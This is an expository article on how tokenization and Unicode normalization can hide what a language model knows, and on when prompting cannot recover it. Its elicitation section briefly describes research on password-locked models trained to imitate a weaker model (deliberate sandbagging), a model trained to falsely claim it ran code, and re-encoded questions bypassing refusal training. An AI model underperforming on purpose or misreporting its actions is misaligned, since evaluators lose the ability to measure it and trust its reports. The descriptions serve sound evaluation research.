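# How Tokenization Can Hide What a Language Model Knows

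## How text becomes tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a single byte, and each one has a number in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The network works only with these numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into numbers before the network runs and converts the network's output numbers back into text.

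For a long time, tokens were words. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of the subject, describes the problem with this approach. A word list is finite, and systems replaced every word outside it with the same "unknown" placeholder. This erased names and technical terms, and the problem was worse in languages that build many forms from one stem. Smaller units solve most of this problem, because a few pieces can spell a word that isn't on the list, but a token may no longer match anything a reader would call a word.

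### From characters to vectors

The string "Hello world." has twelve characters, counting the space and the full stop. Unicode, the international standard for digital text, assigns each character or combining mark a number called a code point. Code points are written in hexadecimal, so capital H is U+0048 and é is U+00E9. The Unicode Consortium never changes or withdraws an assignment after making it.

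Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and usually convert code points to bytes with UTF-8. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, space or period, so "Hello world." takes twelve bytes, beginning 48 65 6C in hexadecimal. An é takes two, C3 A9. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers on 100 languages, gives two to three bytes per character for Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari (the script of Hindi), and three to four for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The same amount of writing therefore takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, even before it is tokenized.

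The tokenizer then works in stages. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, lists four stages: a normalizer, a pre-tokenizer, the segmentation algorithm, and a last step that adds special tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text.

Normalization is an optional step that rewrites characters. It exists partly because Unicode offers more than one way to build some visible characters, as a course page from the University of Illinois explains. Some normalizers change much more. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the tokenizer of one version of BERT, an early Google model, turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?", and the network cannot recover the lost capitals and accents. SentencePiece, a tokenizer from Google that many models use, also normalizes by default, though less drastically. In *SentencePiece*,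 Kudo and Richardson (2018) call their design lossless, but they guarantee only that decoding returns the *normalized* text. Our string passes through normalization unchanged because it contains nothing to rewrite.

Next the pre-tokenizer splits the text into word-like chunks, using rules that differ between tokenizers. BERT's splits at spaces and punctuation and discards the spaces. The pre-tokenizer for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits in the same places but keeps each space attached to the word after it, so "Hello world." becomes "Hello", " world" and ".". The tokenizer of T5, another Google model, splits only at spaces and leaves the full stop on the end of "world". SentencePiece can skip this stage, which is useful for Chinese and Japanese, which are written without spaces between words.

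Segmentation splits the text into pieces that are in the vocabulary. Kudo and Richardson show the result for "Hello world." with a small vocabulary of 1,000 entries: `_He`, `ll`, `o`, `_world` and `.`. The underscore stands for a space, and SentencePiece adds one at the start. The token numbers are 151, 88, 21, 887 and 6. These are only labels, so their relative size doesn't matter.

The network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. The model holds a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and for token 151 it looks up row 151. In a lecture that Solve It transcribed, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows the line of code that creates this table and explains that its rows feed into the transformer, the standard network design. The values in the rows come from training. Nobody enters the token's spelling, so the model can learn only from the data that token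 151 consists of a space, an H and an e.

### Byte-pair encoding

The most common method for choosing which pieces go into the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language so that translation systems could handle words absent from their training data, such as German compounds. BPE starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a training corpus, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats.

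Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u and g occurs 20 times (10 in "hug", 5 in "pug" and 5 in "hugs"), more than any other pair, so the first merge creates "ug".

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The five words afterwards |
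|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

Each merge changes the counts for the next. At first, p + u was the second most common pair, with 17 occurrences. Five of those came from "pug", where the u is now part of "ug", so the count for p + u drops to 12, below that of u + n. After three merges the vocabulary has ten entries, the seven letters plus three new tokens. The procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose.

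To segment a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes b·ug, and "unhug", which is not in the corpus, becomes un·hug. The corpus had no m, so the tokenizer can only replace the m in "mug" with an unknown token. GPT-2's tokenizer avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so it can encode any text. Its vocabulary of 50,257 consists of those 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most open models today either start from bytes or can fall back on them. Vocabularies have also grown. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries, and Google's Gemma 3 has about 262,000.

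How text is split depends on how often strings occur, and on meaning only to the extent that frequent strings happen to be meaningful. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of Karpathy's lecture, 127 is one token while 677 and 804 each split into two, for no arithmetical reason. A larger vocabulary would leave fewer such splits but make the model larger. According to Sennrich and colleagues, a small vocabulary keeps the model compact but makes texts longer, which takes more computation and forces the network to carry information over greater distances.

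### One string, one default segmentation

BPE involves no chance. The starting symbols are the same every time and so is the order of the merges, so a given string always yields the same tokens. That sequence is the string's default segmentation. (Most papers say "canonical tokenization", but "canonical" already has a different meaning in Unicode.)

To decode tokens back into text, the software looks up the text of each token and joins the pieces, so many different token sequences can produce the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2. The default encoding of "the" is the single token 1169, but 83 followed by 258 ("t" plus "he") and 400 followed by 68 ("th" plus "e") also decode to "the", and a reader of the decoded text could not tell which sequence produced it. The number of alternatives grows exponentially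 with the length of the text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 encodings for the string "Hello, world", though the model in that example puts nearly all its probability on the default one.

The default tokenization often has the fewest tokens or the longest pieces, but not always. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "inging", which would cover the invented word "Thinging" in two tokens, but the order of the merges produces three, "T", "hing" and "ing". A word's token can also depend on whether a space comes before it. In GPT-2, "the" is token 1169 at the very start of a text but token 262 in the middle of a sentence, where it follows a space. The model has to learn from examples that both tokens represent the same word.

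Some systems vary the segmentation on purpose. SentencePiece has a mode that samples a different split on each call, and Kudo and Richardson show it splitting "New York" several ways in five attempts. Researchers devised this to make translation models more robust. Most language models, however, use a deterministic tokenizer, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Fertility

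Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a common measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts a text. A fertility of 1, the minimum, means that the vocabulary contains every word in the text (*How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, 2020).

Hugging Face trains a miniature BPE tokenizer on four English sentences and tests it on "This is not a token." The output is "This", " is", a space on its own, "n", "o", "t", " a", " token" and ".", which is nine tokens for five words, a fertility of 9/5 = 1.8. Four of the nine tokens go to "not" and the space before it, because "not" does not occur in the training sentences. The word "token" is a single token because three of the four sentences contain it or a longer word built on it.

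Full-size tokenizers do better on English. Gubler measured 1.3 tokens per word for the tokenizer of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in 2025, compared with 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. Czech and Polish took between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the tokenizer. The highest figure was 7.5, for GPT-2 on Hindi. Gubler also reports that GPT-2's Hindi tokens averaged only 1.7 bytes, which is less than one Devanagari character, since each takes three bytes. Gemma 3's tokens averaged 9.3 bytes on the same text.

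Fertility figures are hard to compare across languages. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so Gubler counts characters instead. Gemma 3's score of 0.37 tokens per character on Thai therefore can't be meaningfully compared with 1.3 tokens per word for English. Comparing two tokenizers on the same language is much safer. Fertility measures the tokenizer's output, and Gubler did not test whether it predicts how well a model does on any task.

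### Why the choices come early

A tokenizer is hard to change later because the network is trained on its output. Developers first train the tokenizer on a sample of text and freeze it. They then convert the whole training corpus into token numbers, and only then train the network. They have to settle the vocabulary size in advance because it determines how many rows the vector table has and how many tokens the network chooses among at each step. If they swapped in another tokenizer afterwards, the network would receive numbers whose rows it had learned to associate with different text.

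Few developers revisit their choice of tokenizer. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats a finished tokenizer as a black box that any language model can use, and notes that many models share one from OpenAI. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) objects to this habit, arguing that a tokenizer and a model cannot adapt to each other when the tokenizer is fixed and separate.

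The network itself is usually trained in two broad phases. In the first, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers instead of continuing the text.

With a deterministic tokenizer, the training text in both phases has only its default segmentation. Vieira and colleagues point out that a string's other segmentations will never appear in such a corpus, no matter how large it grows. Tokens that are in the vocabulary but rarely occur have a similar, less absolute problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite work showing that these tokens stay under-trained, so their rows in the table carry little information that the network can use. A model may therefore have read a great deal about a city under one sequence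 of numbers and almost nothing under another, although both sequences spell the city's name.

Suppose someone asks the model about that city, the name arrives as the unfamiliar sequence of tokens, and the answer is wrong. An evaluator who looks only at the text and the score will record a gap in the model's knowledge, and sometimes that will be correct. But a model that has the facts could get the same score because it couldn't connect the input to them, so the score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing.

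## What it means for prompting to be unable to recover knowledge

After a wrong answer about that city, an evaluator would naturally ask again with a different prompt. It might tell the model to reason step by step, include some solved examples, or ask the model to repeat the question before answering. This is part of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Whether a better prompt can help depends partly on how the tokenizer processed the question.

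### The definition

Let x be a test item, τ the tokenizer, M the model and p an instruction placed before x. The model receives the tokens τ(p·x), where p·x is the string p followed by x, and a scoring rule s converts its answer to a number, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The prompt-elicitable score, shown in the first row of this table, is the highest score that any instruction achieves. In the other rows, the evaluator may change more than the instruction.

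| What may change besides the instruction | Best score | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max s(M, τ(p·x)) | unchanged |
| The item's characters, but not its meaning (re-encoding) | max s(M, τ(p·x̃)), where x̃ is a rewriting of x | unchanged |
| How the string is cut into tokens (retokenization) | max s(M, t), where t decodes to p·x | unchanged |
| The weights, through light further training (fine-tuning) | max s(M′, τ(p·x)) | changed |
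| The vocabulary | max s(M″, τ″(p·x)) | changed |

A tokenizer ceiling exists when the first score is lower than one of the others because of how the text is encoded. The cause of the gap matters because fine-tuning often raises scores for reasons unrelated to tokens. One check is to repeat the same training with items that use an encoding the model already handles well. If the training helps just as much, the original encoding was probably not the problem.

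The choice of p needs a limit too. Otherwise, the instruction for a question about the capital of France could be "Answer Paris", and every model would get full marks. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) allows only "reasonable" prompts, which don't supply the skill being tested. If the task is to translate French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. For a tokenizer ceiling, it is simplest to use one instruction for the whole test set and average the scores, so that the instruction can't be tailored to single items.

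Nobody can try every prompt, so a measured score is only a lower bound on the best score that prompting could elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt may work better. For some encoding problems, however, a short proof covers every possible prompt.

### Distinctions erased before the model

These two Python programs differ only in the indentation of the last line:

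```
total = 0                  total = 0
for n in [1, 2, 3]:        for n in [1, 2, 3]:
    total += n                 total += n
    print(total)           print(total)
```

The program on the left prints three numbers and the one on the right prints one, but a tokenizer that shrinks every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space produces the same tokens for both. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) warn of this in *MoganBert-TR*, which describes their tokenizer for Turkish text and code. They tested whether several tokenizers could convert 540 code files to tokens and back without loss. Theirs scored 100%, and the tokenizer of BERTurk, an older Turkish model, scored 0%. A failed round trip is easy to check for and warns that two texts may share the same tokens, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the loss may happen in decoding.

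Suppose we ask the model how many lines each of the two programs, x and x′, prints. The model is a function M from token sequences to probability distributions over outputs. If τ(p·x) = τ(p·x′), then M(τ(p·x)) = M(τ(p·x′)), because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. This holds for any weights, so fine-tuning the model or making it larger won't help it tell the programs apart. Step-by-step reasoning won't help either, because the model draws its reasoning from the same distribution in both cases.

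If the model answers "three" with probability q, it answers "one" with probability at most 1 − q, so its expected accuracy over the pair is at most (q + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2. It may still get one of the two right by luck, so a test has to include both programs to expose the problem.

Having τ(x) = τ(x′) does not quite guarantee that prompting cannot recover the difference between x and x′. A tokenizer that strips spaces from the start of a text gives "the" and " the" the same tokens, but after the instruction "Repeat:" the space is no longer at the start, and the tokens can differ. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general point that common tokenizers decode piece by piece but need not encode that way. The evaluator therefore has to compare the tokens with the instruction in place, and use the same instruction for both items. A user who adds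 "the last line is indented" has put the lost information back in words, and a model that can open the original file with a software tool may also recover it.

Gastaldi and colleagues treat a tokenizer as an encoder paired with a decoder. The pair is exact if encoding and then decoding returns every text unchanged, so an exact tokenizer never gives two different texts the same tokens. Their main theorem is about a model that would learn the probabilities of token sequences perfectly given unlimited data. The model's decoded output would then match the true probabilities of texts if and only if encoding and then decoding preserves those probabilities. In their toy example, three texts have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The encoder gives the last two the same tokens, and the decoder turns the first text's tokens into the wrong text, so the decoded probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.8 however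 much data the model sees.

The real causes they list include lowercasing, stripping accents, standardizing spaces, and replacing unfamiliar symbols with an unknown token. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, describes another, a compatibility normalization that turns exponents into ordinary digits, so that 2⁵ becomes 25. This changed the test sets as well as the training text, and DeepMind recommended lossless normalization for the future. The loss matters only when the answer depends on the missing information, so a question about who wrote the Python program would be unaffected.

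### Distinctions the model rarely saw

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer with random starting weights and ordinary training, different token sequences lead, with probability one, to different internal states at the last position. The network therefore almost never merges two inputs that the tokenizer kept apart. The proof uses the squared distance between two such states, which is a very smooth function of the weights, of a type that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set. It can't be zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights separates the two sequences, and the paper shows that training doesn't push the weights into the small set. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two sequences with the same state. There are exceptions, such as two vocabulary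 entries with exactly the same vector. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the states differ, and the model may never have learned to use the difference.

This can easily happen to tokens that are missing from the training text. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a check of all 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary. A large group of them, including the native numerals of Indic scripts, never occurred in the corpus, so the developers changed the corpus. Otherwise, the Hindi numeral ७ would have had its own token, but the model would not have learned to connect it to the number seven.

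Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that make a model behave as if the input were something else. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of the single token "fortawesome". A model asked about it describes a game about building forts, but correctly describes a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", with a space. *GlitchPatch* replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model's weights. Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, meaning that the model could repeat them, spell them and count their characters.

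Those models evidently had the ability already, so this is good evidence that a retokenized score can exceed the default one. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling on prompting, because the tests changed the tokens but kept the wording of each task fixed, and some other wording might have worked as well. The tests also measured how well the models handled strings rather than what they knew about the world.

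### Knowledge the model doesn't use until asked

Suppose a model can spell a word but miscounts its letters. An instruction to spell the word first might correct the count. The tokenizer helped cause the error by packing several letters into one token, but if the instruction works, there is no tokenizer ceiling here, because the prompt-elicitable score already includes the best instruction.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a model can compute something and not use it. It tested six open-weight models on a counting task, using linear readouts of their internal states. The count was readable at every depth tested, but the models did not use that signal when answering. Turning on a reasoning mode raised counting capacity in some cases and lowered it in others. The task wasn't about letters inside tokens, so the result shows only that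 this kind of failure is possible.

### Text the model cannot write

Encoding problems can affect answers as well as questions. If no sequence of tokens decodes to a string, the model cannot produce that string, whatever its prompt or weights. Byte fallback removes this limit by spelling out any character in bytes, but some models lack it. For example, *GIRT-Model* (2024) used Google's T5 to write templates for software bug reports, but T5's tokenizer dropped line breaks and replaced a comment mark with an unknown token. The developers fixed this by adding the missing strings to the vocabulary.

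*The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) studied T5's translation of questions into SPARQL, a database query language that uses curly braces and other symbols T5 handles badly. It traced roughly half of 100 wrong outputs to problem characters in the queries. Replacing the query symbols with strings T5 handles well made the model more accurate, though part of the gain came from fixing other errors. In roughly 30% of the cases that the new vocabulary fixed, T5 had originally put variables in the wrong order.

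When a model can't output a brace, whether prompting can solve the problem depends on the scoring rule. A user can ask the model to write LEFTBRACE wherever a brace belongs and convert the output afterwards. This works if the scoring rule accepts converted text, but no prompt will work if the model must output the brace itself.

### Retyping the question

Under the definition, retyping a question in another script is re-encoding rather than prompting, because it changes x. Leaving x unchanged and telling the model to transliterate it before answering is prompting. If this works, there is no ceiling, but it can't work when the tokenizer has already erased the relevant distinction.

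Retyping can also give away part of the answer. Hebrew normally omits most vowels, so the same three letters can be read as *sefer* (book) or *sapar* (barber). Anyone who writes the word in Latin letters has to choose a reading, and that choice helps the model answer, as in the dictionary problem. Replacing ७ with 7 is safer because it can be done with a simple table, without interpreting the question.

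A soft prompt consists of vectors, adjusted by training, that go into the network before the question in place of words. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists soft prompts under fine-tuning. Counting them as fine-tuning rather than prompting seems right here too, because there may be no instruction a user could type that would produce the same vectors.

### Revealing or teaching

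If fine-tuning raises the score, it may have revealed knowledge that was already in the model, or it may have taught the model something new. Deeb and Roger (2024) separated these possibilities in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, a study of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that nobody could work out from the first group, such as the years of unrelated historical events. For facts from the original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of its earlier level. The retraining couldn't have supplied those answers, so most of them must still have been in the weights. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it compares raw accuracies, which include correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. The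 design also needs a control model that never learned either group of facts, which should gain nothing from the retraining.

The same approach would suit a tokenizer problem. An evaluator could fine-tune the model on some questions in the troublesome encoding, then test it on unrelated facts in that encoding. If the score rises to the level the model reaches with well-encoded text, the model already knew the facts, and fine-tuning taught it to read the encoding.

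Whether the facts were "in" the model before that depends on the definition of knowledge, and there is no agreed definition. Greenblatt and colleagues would say that the model did not have the capability, because their definition requires some prompt to bring it out. Deeb and Roger ask whether the weights would have been predictably different if the true answer had been different, and by that test the facts were present. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a classifier on the model's internal states and checks whether it recognises correct answers better than the model's output probabilities do. In a survey for *Defining Knowledge* (2024), philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions, and *Beyond Questions* (2026) still describes the matter as controversial. A tokenizer ceiling can exist under any of these views, since its definition only compares scores.

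Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. It adds up the model's losses on successive training examples, each taken before the model trains on that example, and subtracts the finished model's total loss on the same number of new examples. Suppose the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model's loss on new examples averages 1 bit per example. The excess is 6 − 4 = 2 bits, which suggests that one example was enough to show the model what to do. If the loss instead fell steadily from 3 bits to 1 over 500 examples, the excess would be about 500 bits. A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

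Restricting how much of the model training can change gives a similar signal. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen to claim falsely that it had run code, which it was already known to do under rare prompts. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the behaviour reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, the figure was 0%. Unrestricted training taught all three behaviours, so it did not reveal this difference.

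I would expect these measures to misjudge some tokenizer problems.

 

Donoway and colleagues discuss tasks made up of n separate pieces, each of which must appear in training at least once. The expected number of examples is then roughly n log n. For 1,000 unfamiliar tokens that appear one at a time and at random, the expected number is about 7,500. A model might need all of those examples just to learn to read the questions. Judging by the bit count, training would then appear to have taught the model the answers, even if it had known them all from the start.

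### Refusals, weak prompts and ignorance

Safety training can make a model refuse a question that it read without difficulty. If re-encoding the question bypasses that training, the score rises and the result looks like a tokenizer ceiling. Testing with harmless questions avoids this confusion, as does testing a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse.

A weak prompt can also produce a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues created such gaps deliberately by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. The tokenizer did not cause these gaps, and prompting could also have closed them, because a prompt with the password would have worked just as well.

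A model that doesn't know a fact should fail in every encoding, and practice on unrelated facts should not help it. But a model that practice doesn't help may still know the fact. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a subject that the password had never locked, the training did little to unlock the other subjects. Similarly, practice questions that don't contain the troublesome tokens might leave the score low even if the model knows the facts.

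## Composed and decomposed characters

A question can reach a model in unfamiliar tokens even when every letter looks ordinary on the screen. Unicode can represent é either as the single code point U+00E9 or as a plain e followed by U+0301, a combining accent that software draws over the preceding letter. In UTF-8 the single code point is stored as the bytes C3 A9 and the pair as 65 CC 81, so the two versions share no bytes. A reader can't tell them apart, but a program that compares bytes will treat the two spellings of "café" as different words, and so will many tokenizers.

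Sequences like these are canonically equivalent, which means they represent the same character and should always look the same. Normalization turns equivalent sequences into identical ones. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode standard, defines four forms. NFD stores letters and marks separately, and NFC merges them where it can. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace styled characters with plain ones.

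Decomposed text occurs in ordinary use. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* reports that the macOS Finder still decomposes file names. A French or Korean title copied from a file name may therefore be decomposed. English rarely has the problem because all four normalization forms leave unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation unchanged, so an evaluator who tests only in English is unlikely to notice it.

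### How normalization works

The procedure first splits every composed character into its parts, and splits those parts again if it can. It then sorts the marks on each letter into a fixed order. NFD stops there, while NFC then merges letters and marks into composed characters.

Vietnamese ế has a circumflex, which belongs to the vowel, and an acute accent, which marks the tone. Its single code point, U+1EBF, splits into ê and an acute accent, and ê then splits into e and a circumflex. A file might contain any of the three versions: E1 BA BF, C3 AA CC 81 or 65 CC 82 CC 81. NFC converts all of them to the first. It does not convert é followed by a circumflex, which is different text in Unicode because both marks sit above the letter and their order determines which one is closer to it.

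Korean composition needs only arithmetic. Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and Unicode lists the 11,172 modern blocks in a regular order. There are 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings, one of which is "no final consonant". With each group numbered from zero, the code point of a block is

44,032 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + ending,

where 44,032 is AC00 in hexadecimal, the code point of the first block. In 한 (*han*), the initial is number 18, the vowel is number 0 and the ending is number 4. The result is 44,032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54,620, or U+D55C. The block takes three bytes and the three jamo take nine, so a tokenizer that fell back on single bytes would spend nine tokens instead of three. The syllable is the same either way, so this is a different matter from asking a model to reason about the jamo inside a block.

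| Character | NFC code points | NFC bytes | NFD code points | NFD bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | U+0065 U+0301 | 65 CC 81 |
| ế (Vietnamese) | U+1EBF | E1 BA BF | U+0065 U+0302 U+0301 | 65 CC 82 CC 81 |
| 한 (Korean) | U+D55C | ED 95 9C | U+1112 U+1161 U+11AB | E1 84 92 E1 85 A1 E1 86 AB |
| ẹ́ (Yorùbá) | U+1EB9 U+0301 | E1 BA B9 CC 81 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0301 | 65 CC A3 CC 81 |
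| ढ़ (Hindi) | U+0922 U+093C | E0 A4 A2 E0 A4 BC | U+0922 U+093C | E0 A4 A2 E0 A4 BC |

The sorting step matters most in scripts that put several marks on one letter. In fully marked Arabic, a letter can carry both a vowel sign and a shadda, which doubles the consonant. A file may store the two marks in either order. Unicode gives each kind of mark a number called its combining class, and the procedure sorts by that number and keeps marks of the same class in their original order. The vowel sign fatha has class 30 and the shadda has class 33, so the fatha goes first. The letter dal with a shadda and then a fatha, D8 AF D9 91 D9 8E, becomes D8 AF D9 8E D9 91.

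This order of marks need not make linguistic sense. The Unicode Consortium guarantees only that equivalent strings end up with the same order. Professional corpora don't always follow it. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2025) shows this with the Arabic word for "number". One well-known collection has the word's marks in the standard order and another does not, so combining the two without normalizing them would produce two versions of the word.

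Gorman and Pinter recommend NFD or NFKD for enforcing the order of the marks, and their summary of the four forms mentions sorting only for those two. All four forms sort the marks according to the Unicode Consortium's annex, so NFC would also have worked.

### Letters that NFC leaves in pieces

Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria and Benin with more than 40 million speakers, puts a dot under some vowels to show that they are open and an accent above to show tone. Both marks can change a word's meaning. Accents alone distinguish *ọwọ́* (hand), *ọwọ̀* (broom) and *ọ̀wọ̀* (respect). Unicode has a code point for ẹ and one for é, but none for ẹ́. If someone types é and then adds the dot, NFC separates the accent from the e, combines the e with the dot, and leaves the accent as its own code point. It handles ẹ̀, ọ́ and ọ̀ the same way, since they also have no single code point.

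Vietnamese ệ also has a dot below and a mark above, yet it has its own code point, U+1EC7. *Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) attributes the difference to timing. The Vietnamese letters were already in the standard in 2001, when Unicode fixed its composition rules so that text in NFC would remain in NFC under every later version. If Unicode added ẹ́ now, NFC would have to split it, because otherwise older text that stores it in two parts would no longer be normalized. Túbòsún still asks Unicode to add the four letters, but by this account, normalized text would never contain them.

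Eight Devanagari letters, U+0958 to U+095F, each combine a basic consonant with a dot called a nuqta. Each letter has its own code point, but Unicode excludes them from composition, so normalization splits them and never puts them back together. The letter ढ़ therefore grows from three bytes (E0 A5 9D) to six, even in the "composed" form.

NFKC separates the nuqta from its letter, rather than composing the two as Gorman and Pinter write. According to the Unicode Consortium, an excluded character cannot occur in any of the four normalization forms. Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues (2022) likewise observe in *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* that normalization splits single-character forms in Brahmic scripts, such as Devanagari, but composes them in Arabic. The mistake doesn't undermine Gorman and Pinter's experiment on Hindi, described below, because normalization makes the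 two spellings of a word identical whether the shared form is whole or split.

### What NFKC throws away

Compatibility equivalence is a looser relation between characters that may look different. NFKC turns the superscript in i⁹ into an ordinary 9, the single character Ⅳ into the letters IV, and the ligature ﬁ into f and i. The Fraktur letter 𝔗, which takes four bytes in UTF-8, becomes a plain T. A mathematician may use 𝔗 and T for different things in the same formula, but NFKC turns them into the same letter.

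The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. It compares NFKC to changing the case of letters, which is useful for some kinds of matching but not always appropriate. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, favours NFC for most research because NFC keeps text compact without changing how it looks.

DeepMind's Gopher lost exponents in this way. As with the two Python programs, no prompt can restore the difference afterwards.

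NFC also replaces the ångström sign, U+212B, with the letter Å, U+00C5, so the output doesn't show which one the writer used. But Unicode defines the two as the same text, so the loss matters only if the question is about the code points themselves.

### Which tokenizers normalize

*From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026) examined the tokenizers of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late November 2025. Of these, 242 used NFC and 9 used another normalization form, which suggests that about half apply no Unicode normalization. Only 255 of the tokenizers were distinct, however, and downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Van der Goot also warns that normalization is hard to detect when it is mixed with other processing.

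GPT-2 and Llama 3 have no normalizer. Alibaba's Qwen 3 applies NFC. SentencePiece applies NFKC unless the developer chooses otherwise, as Kudo and Richardson explain, so a model's behaviour depends on the library's settings as well as on the library.

Without normalization, nothing is lost, but the network must learn two spellings. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects models, notes that a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é". Often the decomposed version has no token of its own. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer doesn't count combining marks as letters, so it cuts the word wherever one occurs. In NFD, "résumé" becomes four chunks: "re", an accent, "sume" and another accent. BPE never merges across chunks, so the word takes at least four tokens, however large the vocabulary. NFC fixes this for "résumé" but not for Yorùbá, where the accent on ẹ́ is still a separate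 code point and still cuts the word.

Gorman and Pinter note that models that work directly on bytes or characters have the same difficulty, because C3 A9 and 65 CC 81 are different inputs for them too.

### How common the problem is, and what it costs

*The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 25,000 Yorùbá sentences that editors prepared for volunteers to read aloud. The editors checked the tone marks word by word in 2022. When the team prepared the text for release, it found that 15,451 of 25,001 lines, or 62%, were not in NFC. Some sentences contained à as one code point and ì as two. The letter í alone accounted for 25,158 of the decomposed characters. The Unicode Consortium describes text outside NFC as rare, which may be true of the web as a whole but is not true of this corpus.

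Converting the corpus to NFC made its spelling consistent, but some letters still took more than one code point. Of the 24,905 sentences left after cleaning, 90.9% contained at least one of the four letters that have no single code point in Unicode. Another 35 sentences had used U+0329, a short vertical line, instead of U+0323, the dot below. The two marks look alike in many fonts, but they are not canonically equivalent, so NFC doesn't merge them, and Túbòsún and colleagues had to replace U+0329 with U+0323.

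Arabic script has many such lookalikes. Doctor and colleagues give one correct and five incorrect spellings of the Arabic word for "leader". Three of the incorrect spellings look identical to the correct one, and the other two differ from it only by extra dots. NFC corrects only one of the five. Doctor and colleagues wrote further rules for eight languages, including Urdu, Sindhi and Uyghur, and found statistically significant improvements in translation and language modelling in most conditions. These rules go well beyond NFC, so canonical equivalence alone can't explain the gains.

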